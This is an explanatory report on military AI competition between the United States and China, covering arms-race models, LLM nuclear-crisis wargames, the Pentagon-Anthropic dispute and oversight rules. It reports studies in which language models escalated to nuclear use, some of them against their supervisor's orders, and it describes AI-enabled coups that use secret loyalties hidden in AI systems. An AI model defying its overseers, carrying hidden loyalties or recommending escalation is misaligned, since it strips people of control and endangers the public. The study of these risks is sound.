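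A runaway race needs both countries to react. If their fractions differ, arms levels still settle as long as the two fractions multiply to less than 1. If the United States reacted at 1.5 and China at 0.2, the product would be 0.3, well below 1. China's steady budgets give some reason to hope that its fraction is low, at least for total spending.

Richardson found that his equations fit European military spending from 1909 to 1913 well. Later researchers had more trouble fitting them to the Cold War, because a superpower's own spending in one year often predicted its next budget better than its rival's spending did. The model is more useful for thinking through a policy than for forecasting military budgets.

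### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that took place during an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

Critics objected that Wallace had counted each world war once for every pair of countries that fought. Paul Diehl redid the analysis in 1983, combining those pairs and measuring build-ups differently. In his data, 25% of disputes that followed a build-up on both sides led to war (three of 12), compared with 14% of the others (10 of 74). That difference is far smaller than Wallace's, which was 82% against 4%. Most of the wars in Diehl's data began without an arms race.

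Diehl returned to the question in 2011 with Toby Rider and Michael Findley. According to Kempkey and colleagues, they found that arms races are most dangerous between countries that are already rivals, where they are associated with a markedly higher chance of war. This finding is relevant to the United States and China, which are already rivals.

None of this proves that arms races cause wars. A government that expects a war will arm for it, so the race may be a result of the danger. Studies of disputes also leave out any dispute that a build-up prevented. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for four decades and had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them at the end, but they never fought each other directly on a large scale.

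The kind of race may also matter. Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that races for more weapons are more likely to end in war than races for better ones, partly because each invention gives the lagging country a fresh start. A contest over AI models looks like a race for better weapons, while Hegseth's plan for millions of one-way attack drones looks more like a race for more weapons.

A country may be right to arm even if it knows its rival will respond. Charles Glaser gives the case of a new technology that makes the leading power's existing weapons obsolete. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much better than earlier ones that much of Britain's own fleet lost its value and Germany could compete from an almost equal start. Britain outbuilt Germany and stayed ahead at sea, though this did not prevent war in 1914. If cheap drones make aircraft carriers obsolete, the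 United States can't keep its position by leaving its forces as they are.

### Race or ordinary modernisation?

Scharre (2021) argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that competition in military AI was not an arms race. He used Wallace's definition, which requires at least two countries to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other. Normal growth is 4–5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. AI research made up only about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. Scharre also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

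The earlier spending figures are now out of date. The Pentagon's request for AI computing infrastructure alone is about 3% of its total request for fiscal year 2027. The total defence request is 42% larger than the previous year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

Congress may not approve the full 42% increase. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the $350 billion reconciliation bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Without that money, the increase would shrink to roughly 9%, or to around 15% if Congress accepts a Senate plan to move $69 billion of it into the regular budget.

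The drone money is especially uncertain. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group but put only $1 billion of it in the regular budget. The Senate bill would add $3 billion for the group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Some of the request was also existing work under a new heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it "consolidates and expands" the department's efforts on uncrewed systems.

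China's official defence budget rose by 7% in 2026, the smallest increase since 2021, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*. The official figure of about $277 billion is incomplete, and is lower than the $314 billion that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China had already spent in 2024. But unless the unreported spending is growing much faster than the official budget, this is not yet an arms race by Wallace's test, because only the United States has come close to the required growth rate, and only for a year.

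The test could miss a race in AI, however, because it measures total spending. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department would consider sacrificing some "exquisite weapons" for cheap autonomous ones if the extra money didn't arrive (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). China could then face far more American drones without any rise in the American budget. China's plan for 2026–30 also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, including AI and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes.

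Two countries modernising independently would also buy such weapons, so their motives matter. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among the threats behind the bill. But a Pentagon official explaining the drone request to DefenseScoop (2026) pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. China announced its national AI plan three months after the Pentagon founded Project Maven, which is too soon for Maven to have been the main reason. Each country is probably reacting partly to the other and partly to a technology both would want anyway.

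### Weapons that spread through other people's wars

The official's answer about Ukraine fits an argument Kempkey and colleagues made in August 2026. They think regional wars are testing grounds for AI weapons, which then spread to other armies and make great powers want to match them.

Russia's Lancet attack drones use Nvidia processors to recognise targets in the last part of the flight. Ukraine's Avengers system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage. Both countries have cut development times from years to months under the pressure of war.

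Other countries are learning from the drone war in Ukraine. By one estimate, Russia gets about 80% of the most important electronics for its drones from China. As many as 12,000 North Koreans are due to work at a Russian site that builds Iranian Shahed-type drones. Iran uses lessons from Shaheds in Ukraine to improve weapons it later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that regional wars speed up the development and spread of AI weapons. They are much less sure that this makes a war between great powers more likely, and think any increase in that risk may be modest. They rely on case studies and qualitative judgements, so they can't estimate how much of today's spending would have happened without the war in Ukraine.

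If they are right about the spread, American restraint would not stop it, because Russia and Ukraine have their own reasons to keep improving their drones. The United States still contributes to the spread, because its campaign against Iran showed other armies what Maven can do.

### Why AI could make a race worse

Neither side can easily count the other's AI, as Rendall and colleagues warn, and analysts don't agree on what to measure. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* lists research spending, factories, business adoption and deployed systems as possible measures, and warns that people can support any claim about who is ahead by choosing their figures carefully.

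The United States has made expensive mistakes even with weapons that it could count. In 1960 many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful of long-range missiles ready. In Richardson's model, if each country tries to match 60% of its rival's arms, each settles at 25 units. If each overestimates the other's arms by half, it in effect tries to match 90%, and each settles at 100 units, four times as many.

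Competition may also lead armies to cut safety testing. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. No rival was racing the United States to build such an aircraft, so the case only shows the effect deadlines can have. But a race creates deadlines, and Hegseth has already told the Pentagon to accept the risks of imperfect alignment for the sake of speed.

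American progress can speed up China's even if nobody feels threatened, because knowledge spreads. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Knowledge spreads more slowly for weapons that depend on factories and practical skill, such as stealth aircraft, where the American lead lasted for decades.

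Arbel and Tokson also worry that talk of a race can create one, since each side treats the other's hurried investment as a sign of aggression. This complicates their title, because the race will become real if enough officials in both countries believe in it and budget for it.

### What might calm one

Richardson's *k* can differ between weapons. Suppose both countries normally match half of each other's arms, but the United States spends its extra 10 on a sturdier power grid, which China has no reason to match. China then stays at 20 instead of rising to 27. Kempkey and colleagues also consider a defensive advantage stabilising. Rendall and colleagues think it may be more feasible to steer AI towards defence than to restrict what it can do, but they say more research is needed on whether and how this would work.

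The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would fund defences that reassure China as well as one that alarms it. The bill has $500 million for passive protection against drones at American bases and another $2 billion for a counter-drone task force, neither of which threatens China's nuclear deterrent. It also has $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, a missile shield that does threaten that deterrent.

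The effect of arming Taiwan is harder to predict. Mines and short-range anti-ship drones could sink an invasion fleet but could not reach Beijing, so they should deter an invasion without giving China reason to fear an attack. But China's leaders would still see a well-defended Taiwan as a loss, and they might be tempted to attack before the defences were ready. The United States would lower that risk by delivering the weapons quickly instead of announcing them years in advance.

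## Does AI make crises more likely to escalate?

An arms race takes years, but a crisis can turn into a war within days or even minutes. AI may affect how much time leaders have, how well they understand what is happening and how much they risk by shooting first.

### Less time to decide

A leader who learns of a nuclear attack has traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check the warning and choose a response. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that hypersonic glide weapons could cut that time to less than ten minutes. These weapons aren't much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but AI-enabled navigation helps them manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender detects them later. AI is only partly responsible, since Russia and China were testing such weapons before the recent advances in AI.

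Time matters because a leader's first idea may be the worst one. When President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, most of his advisers at first favoured bombing them. He had six days to think before he announced a naval blockade instead. The Americans did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had smaller, tactical nuclear weapons for battlefield use.

AI could also speed up conventional war. A government that fears losing its army or its leaders within hours might plan to fire its nuclear weapons as soon as a warning arrives, or let local commanders decide whether to use them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz raises this danger in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, though he notes that nuclear powers already plan for sudden conventional defeats.

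### When automated systems react to each other

In 2011 two booksellers let programs set their prices for a biology book about flies. One program charged 1.27 times the other seller's price, and the other charged 0.998 times the first seller's. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost more than $23 million. Neither rule was absurd by itself, but prices kept rising because the two numbers multiply to more than 1, as in Richardson's model of an arms race.

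From a starting price of $100, this would take 52 rounds. The booksellers' programs changed their prices about once a day, but programs that reacted every second would complete the 52 rounds in under a minute.

Paul Scharre fears that automated weapons could cause a "flash war" in a similar way. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too wildly, but he told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that nobody can call a time-out in a war. He expects fighting on land, at sea and in the air to take decades to become too fast for people to follow, because drones and missiles need time to travel and armies run out of them. Cyberattacks have no such limits, so he expects automation to spread fastest in cyberwarfare.

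A country can partly protect itself without an agreement. Either bookseller could have prevented the absurd price by setting a maximum, and an army can likewise forbid its systems to strike outside a certain area or use more than a certain amount of force without a new order. These limits would slow its response to a real attack.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The system's satellites had in fact registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

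Petrov spared his superiors from having to decide within minutes, on false information, whether to retaliate. People often credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but nobody knows whether his superiors would have retaliated.

His doubt also made statistical sense. A system might detect 99% of real attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, about 99% of its alarms would be false. In a severe crisis, when the chance might be one in a thousand, 91% of its alarms would be real. An officer is therefore most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when believing it is most dangerous. September 1983 was already tense, because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

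A good AI system might have recognised the sunlight. But engineers have no nuclear attacks to train it on, so they would have to use simulated ones, and nobody could be sure how it would perform in a real crisis.

The operators might also trust it too much. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed problems that the aid had not pointed out, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003 American Patriot batteries misidentified two friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait as threats, and their crews fired, killing three airmen.

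It is harder to tell whether officers in today's wars trust AI too much. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* quotes a media account of Maven operators agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The article adds that an outsider can't know whether the operators were careless or the system was good.

### Bad data and attacks on warning systems

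In the 1980s the Soviet Union also had a computer system called VRYAN, which was supposed to predict a surprise American attack from clues such as the amount of blood in blood banks. According to Scharre, the KGB judged its agents by how much information they sent, so the agents sent a lot of worthless reports.

VRYAN went wrong without enemy interference, but a hacker could deliberately corrupt a modern warning system. The hacker need not work for either side in the crisis. For example, a terrorist group that wanted India and Pakistan to fight might try to convince one of them that the other had launched a missile.

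An attack could be dangerous even if it failed. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* warns that leaders who doubt their nuclear command systems might "lash out" in a crisis. Some satellites and radio links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an American cyberattack on them meant to slow a Chinese invasion fleet could look to Beijing like the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. The United States could lower this risk by not attacking these shared systems, but it would give up a useful way to disrupt the fleet.

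### Fewer soldiers at risk

Governments are probably more willing to send a drone than a pilot into dangerous airspace, so drones may cause more incidents. But the loss of a drone is a weaker reason to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying it would have killed about 150 people and was not proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

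The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found the same pattern in wargames he published in 2022. National security professionals responded less forcefully when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft.

This restraint ends when a drone kills someone. In January 2024 a militia's drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States struck more than 85 targets in response. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make a first clash more likely, but that clash may be less likely to escalate only as long as the losses are limited to machines.

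### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Language models could also influence a crisis through the advice they give. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how three models handle one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers against each other. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. One country had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads.

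Each turn had three steps. In the reflection step, each model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own judgement. In the forecast step, it predicted the opponent's next move. In the decision step, it announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional attacks, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Any nuclear-level action, including a threat, carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made it one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that took the action knew that the escalation was accidental.

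| Share of games that reached this level | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | At least one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack, for example on cities | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |

The table clears up a confusion in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), which calls tactical use "less common" than nuclear threats but also puts it at 95% of games. Each model crossed the tactical threshold less often than it made nuclear threats, but in 20 of the 21 games at least one of the two sides crossed it. (By coincidence, both sides also made nuclear signals in 95% of games.)

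Even so, 95% may be slightly too high. Payne counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on his scale as tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher steps are only threats to destroy cities. A game could therefore be counted even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its less extreme choices. But no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing. Tactical nuclear use made the opponent back down in only 18% of cases by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another.

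### What deadlines did

Nine of the games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against the other models, it won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. Claude's win rate fell from 100% in open-ended games to 33% in games with a deadline.

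In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would continue to do so. On turn 19 of 20, GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident then escalated them into all-out war. A developer who had tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because those scenarios also had different stories. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". The text of another said that all options "must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. This wording probably helped lead the models to consider nuclear weapons.

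The scoring also rewarded escalation. A side gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after someone had crossed the tactical threshold. The models could not see the numbers behind the actions, but they could see which side gained territory. Nuclear strikes weakened both armies, but civilian deaths did not count against the winner. A human player who wanted to win might well have learned to escalate too.

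### Do other experiments agree?

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result at first. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they describe a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the goal, the free choice of moves or chance made the difference.

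In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. Strategists have written a lot about threats and resolve, but much less about how to accept a defeat or stop a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private, because deterrence depends on appearing willing. If these texts are the cause, better game rules alone will not fix the problem.

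*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, gave eight models 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, with different countries in the leading role. The models were not playing for a score. Each question was asked five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, and nuclear threats in 8–22%. The eight models included GPT-5.2, which crossed the tactical threshold in every one of Payne's deadline games.

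Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Games in Payne's tournament lasted 16 turns on average. If each side had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, at least one side would use one in nearly half of all games of that length. That is still far below 95%, so the rules and the stories probably account for much of the rest of the gap.

Jensen and colleagues found a different problem: the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though that gap may partly reflect real differences in policy.

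A model's advice can even depend on the language it reasons in. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a country with a nuclear monopoly competes for a fictional resource, and a nuclear launch wins the game. Some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, according to Jensen and colleagues. Several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the strike was a move in a game.

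*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five older models. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that all five also escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. The most erratic was the only one whose developers had not trained it with human feedback. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 newer models in which some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

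Few of these experiments include people, so it is hard to know whether models escalate more than leaders would. An earlier experiment compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered the models' answers.

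### From a game to a government

No government is known to have given a language model the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and most nuclear powers have said that people will keep that authority. AI Frontiers argues that leaders would never give up their most important decision anyway. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

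Even a leader who makes the final decision depends on advisers, who may depend on AI. Planners usually give a president several options, and people often prefer one in the middle. If a model adds a nuclear threat to a list whose most extreme option was an air strike, the air strike starts to look moderate. An adviser who asks a model only once also won't know whether it would give the opposite advice if asked again.

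Training with AI could influence officers long before a crisis. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which an AI played Russia against human players from NATO countries and put real pressure on their decisions. If such AI opponents are more aggressive than the real Russian government, officers who train against them may learn to overestimate Russia's aggression. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne expects armies to use AI soon in combat decisions well below the nuclear level. Mistakes there would be less catastrophic but much more frequent.

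An army can reduce some of these risks with little effort. It can ask a model every important question many times, changing the order of the options, and show commanders how often the answers differ. It can also test its models under deadlines and in losing positions, because GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most in those conditions.

### How AI could calm a crisis

People misread crises even without AI. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed that a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system showed the aircraft climbing. Unlike Petrov, they would have done better to trust their machine.

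AI could also give leaders more time to think by recognising a missile launch, or a false alarm, a few minutes sooner. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that this could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The benefit is largest if people use AI as a second opinion, and disappears if a government uses the faster warning as a reason to respond faster.

Better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder too. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American intelligence saw the troops gathering and warned the world. The warning helped Ukraine's allies prepare, but it did not stop the invasion, because Russia was willing to attack without surprise. AI can prevent wars that neither side wants by clearing up misunderstandings, but that won't stop a country that has decided to attack.

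AI simulations might even help leaders plan for restraint. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations of conflicts such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. The side that used nuclear weapons first usually did so when it was about to lose the regional war, not when its survival was at stake, and nuclear use often stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions in exercises with people. He treats the results as possible dangers, not predictions. They suggest that a crushing conventional victory could lead the losing side to use nuclear weapons, a danger that supporters of American dominance would have to plan for.

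Horowitz thinks AI could be dangerous at first and useful later. People tend to trust a new technology too much, then too little after it has disappointed them, and only gradually learn what it can do. In a nuclear crisis, an officer who trusts AI too much might accept a false alarm, while one who trusts it too little might ignore it when it correctly reports that an alarm is false.

He also expects governments to take fewer risks with automation if they are confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union was less confident and built Perimeter, a system that by most accounts would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the military leadership did not respond. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted to automate for similar reasons. If American AI made Russia or China doubt their ability to retaliate,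 they might automate more of their nuclear forces, and Americans' safety would then depend on those systems not raising false alarms, such as by mistaking sunlight for missiles.

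## Who would control American military AI?

Supporters of American leadership assume that a democracy can be trusted with powerful weapons because voters, judges and legislators can stop a government that misuses them. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, tested how much these groups can do to restrain the government.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million for AI services, and made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court ruling, Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept bans on using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

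On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. News reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that such questions "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

Six days after the capture, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon threatened to declare it a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to force it to remove its limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.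 He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove its software. Contractors could no longer use Claude in the Pentagon's systems either.

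### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. After public criticism, it added a clearer ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans.

These limits resemble the ones the Pentagon had just rejected, but they are worded differently. The passage OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit depends on the Pentagon's own rules, whereas Anthropic's ban applied regardless of them. OpenAI said its contract refers to the rules as they stood in early 2026, so later changes would not loosen it. Outsiders would need the full contract to judge how strong that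 protection is.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, a federal court in northern California set aside the designation made under the narrower law. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

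The second case depended on a 2018 law about government purchasing. The majority thought the law covered anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stopped working for the government, even with good intentions. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. They also rejected Anthropic's free-speech argument, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

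Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside acts such as "sabotage", so she thought it should mean something similarly deceptive, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the label under the 2018 law stays in force.

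### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that Americans elect their president and Congress but not the heads of AI companies. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, commanders would have to know, perhaps during a battle, whose software was in each system and which uses the supplier prohibited. Amodei accepts much of this, and has written that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

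His best argument is that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. No agency has enough staff to go through all these records, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Mass surveillance could therefore be a "lawful use" even if Congress had never considered it.

The two sides disagree about what should happen until Congress acts. "Any lawful use" lets the government do whatever the law does not yet forbid, while Anthropic's terms add limits set by the company. Those limits are a weak safeguard in the long run, since the company's leaders could change them and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. But a company that refuses to sell does not overrule the voters, because their government can still find another supplier.

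The argument from democracy therefore supports ending Anthropic's contract better than it supports the label. The label also gives the next company more to lose by refusing. The Pentagon's defence of the label is more practical. If the Pentagon really could not rely on Claude, checking each contractor's use of it separately would have been slow and uncertain.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

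If suppliers cannot set limits, the Pentagon's own rules matter more. Its main rule on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon must test the weapons under realistic conditions. Gallego (2026), a letter to Hegseth from the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego, adds that the procedures are meant to keep weapons within a geographical area and let people stop them.

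The directive does not require a human in the loop. In 2023 an official told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. A commander who chooses where and when to release a swarm may have exercised an "appropriate" level of judgment even if nobody approves the individual strikes. The lack of a human-in-the-loop requirement also weakens OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons, which applies only where the rules require human control.

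The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system, so it presumably does not cover Maven. How it applies also depends on how officials classify a weapon. Tan notes that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of policy.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego asked how Hegseth would protect troops and civilians if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

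A revision could improve the directive, for example by defining "appropriate", or weaken it, and Congress would not have to vote on either.

### What Congress's auditors found

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon applies its principles for "Responsible AI". Its auditors asked ten parts of the military about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors then compared the answers with six tenets the Pentagon adopted in 2021, covering matters such as oversight, monitoring and staff training. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results.

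| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operating it? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of its requirements match the tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Will someone monitor its outputs continuously after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |

NPR describes the four projects in the second row as having requirements that were not "aligned" with the tenets. This may mean only that the project teams never considered the tenets, not that they broke them. Some of the projects were also at an early stage.

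The six teams that identified risks may have been more careful than the others, because a team that built a target-recognition system and found no risks in using it may not have looked for them thoroughly.

The ten projects cannot show how common these problems are, since the Pentagon had at least 378 AI projects in February 2026. The auditors did the survey between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so it also cannot show what the strategy has changed.

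GAO found that the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten authorised posts in its Responsible AI office in February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the department's work on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the military said the council could have helped them with problems they had in that period. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan.

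The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but NPR found that it had done neither by 22 October. In any case, nobody can enforce the tenets, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described as "a memo".

Hegseth's strategy has also changed what "Responsible AI" means. According to GAO, the term now includes using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

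### Soldiers who can refuse

If a ruler ignores the rules, the last restraint may be the people who carry out the orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly, and commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators from the building. Within three hours the legislators had voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited the citizens who resisted and the reluctance of soldiers and police.

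Buterin, Aschenbrenner and Amodei all worry that obedient machines would remove this restraint. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examine the danger in most detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone who builds or modifies the systems could give them a secret loyalty that appears only when a coup begins. A small group with sole access to the most capable AI could also use it to plan a coup or hack the forces that might resist. The plotters could be company executives as well as politicians or generals.

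A coup also becomes easier to hide when it needs fewer people. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it. If 100 people have to know, the chance that it stays secret is only 0.6%. If five people can command the machines, the chance is 77%. Real plotters choose people they trust, so 0.6% is probably too low, but they would find it easier to choose five trusted people than 100.

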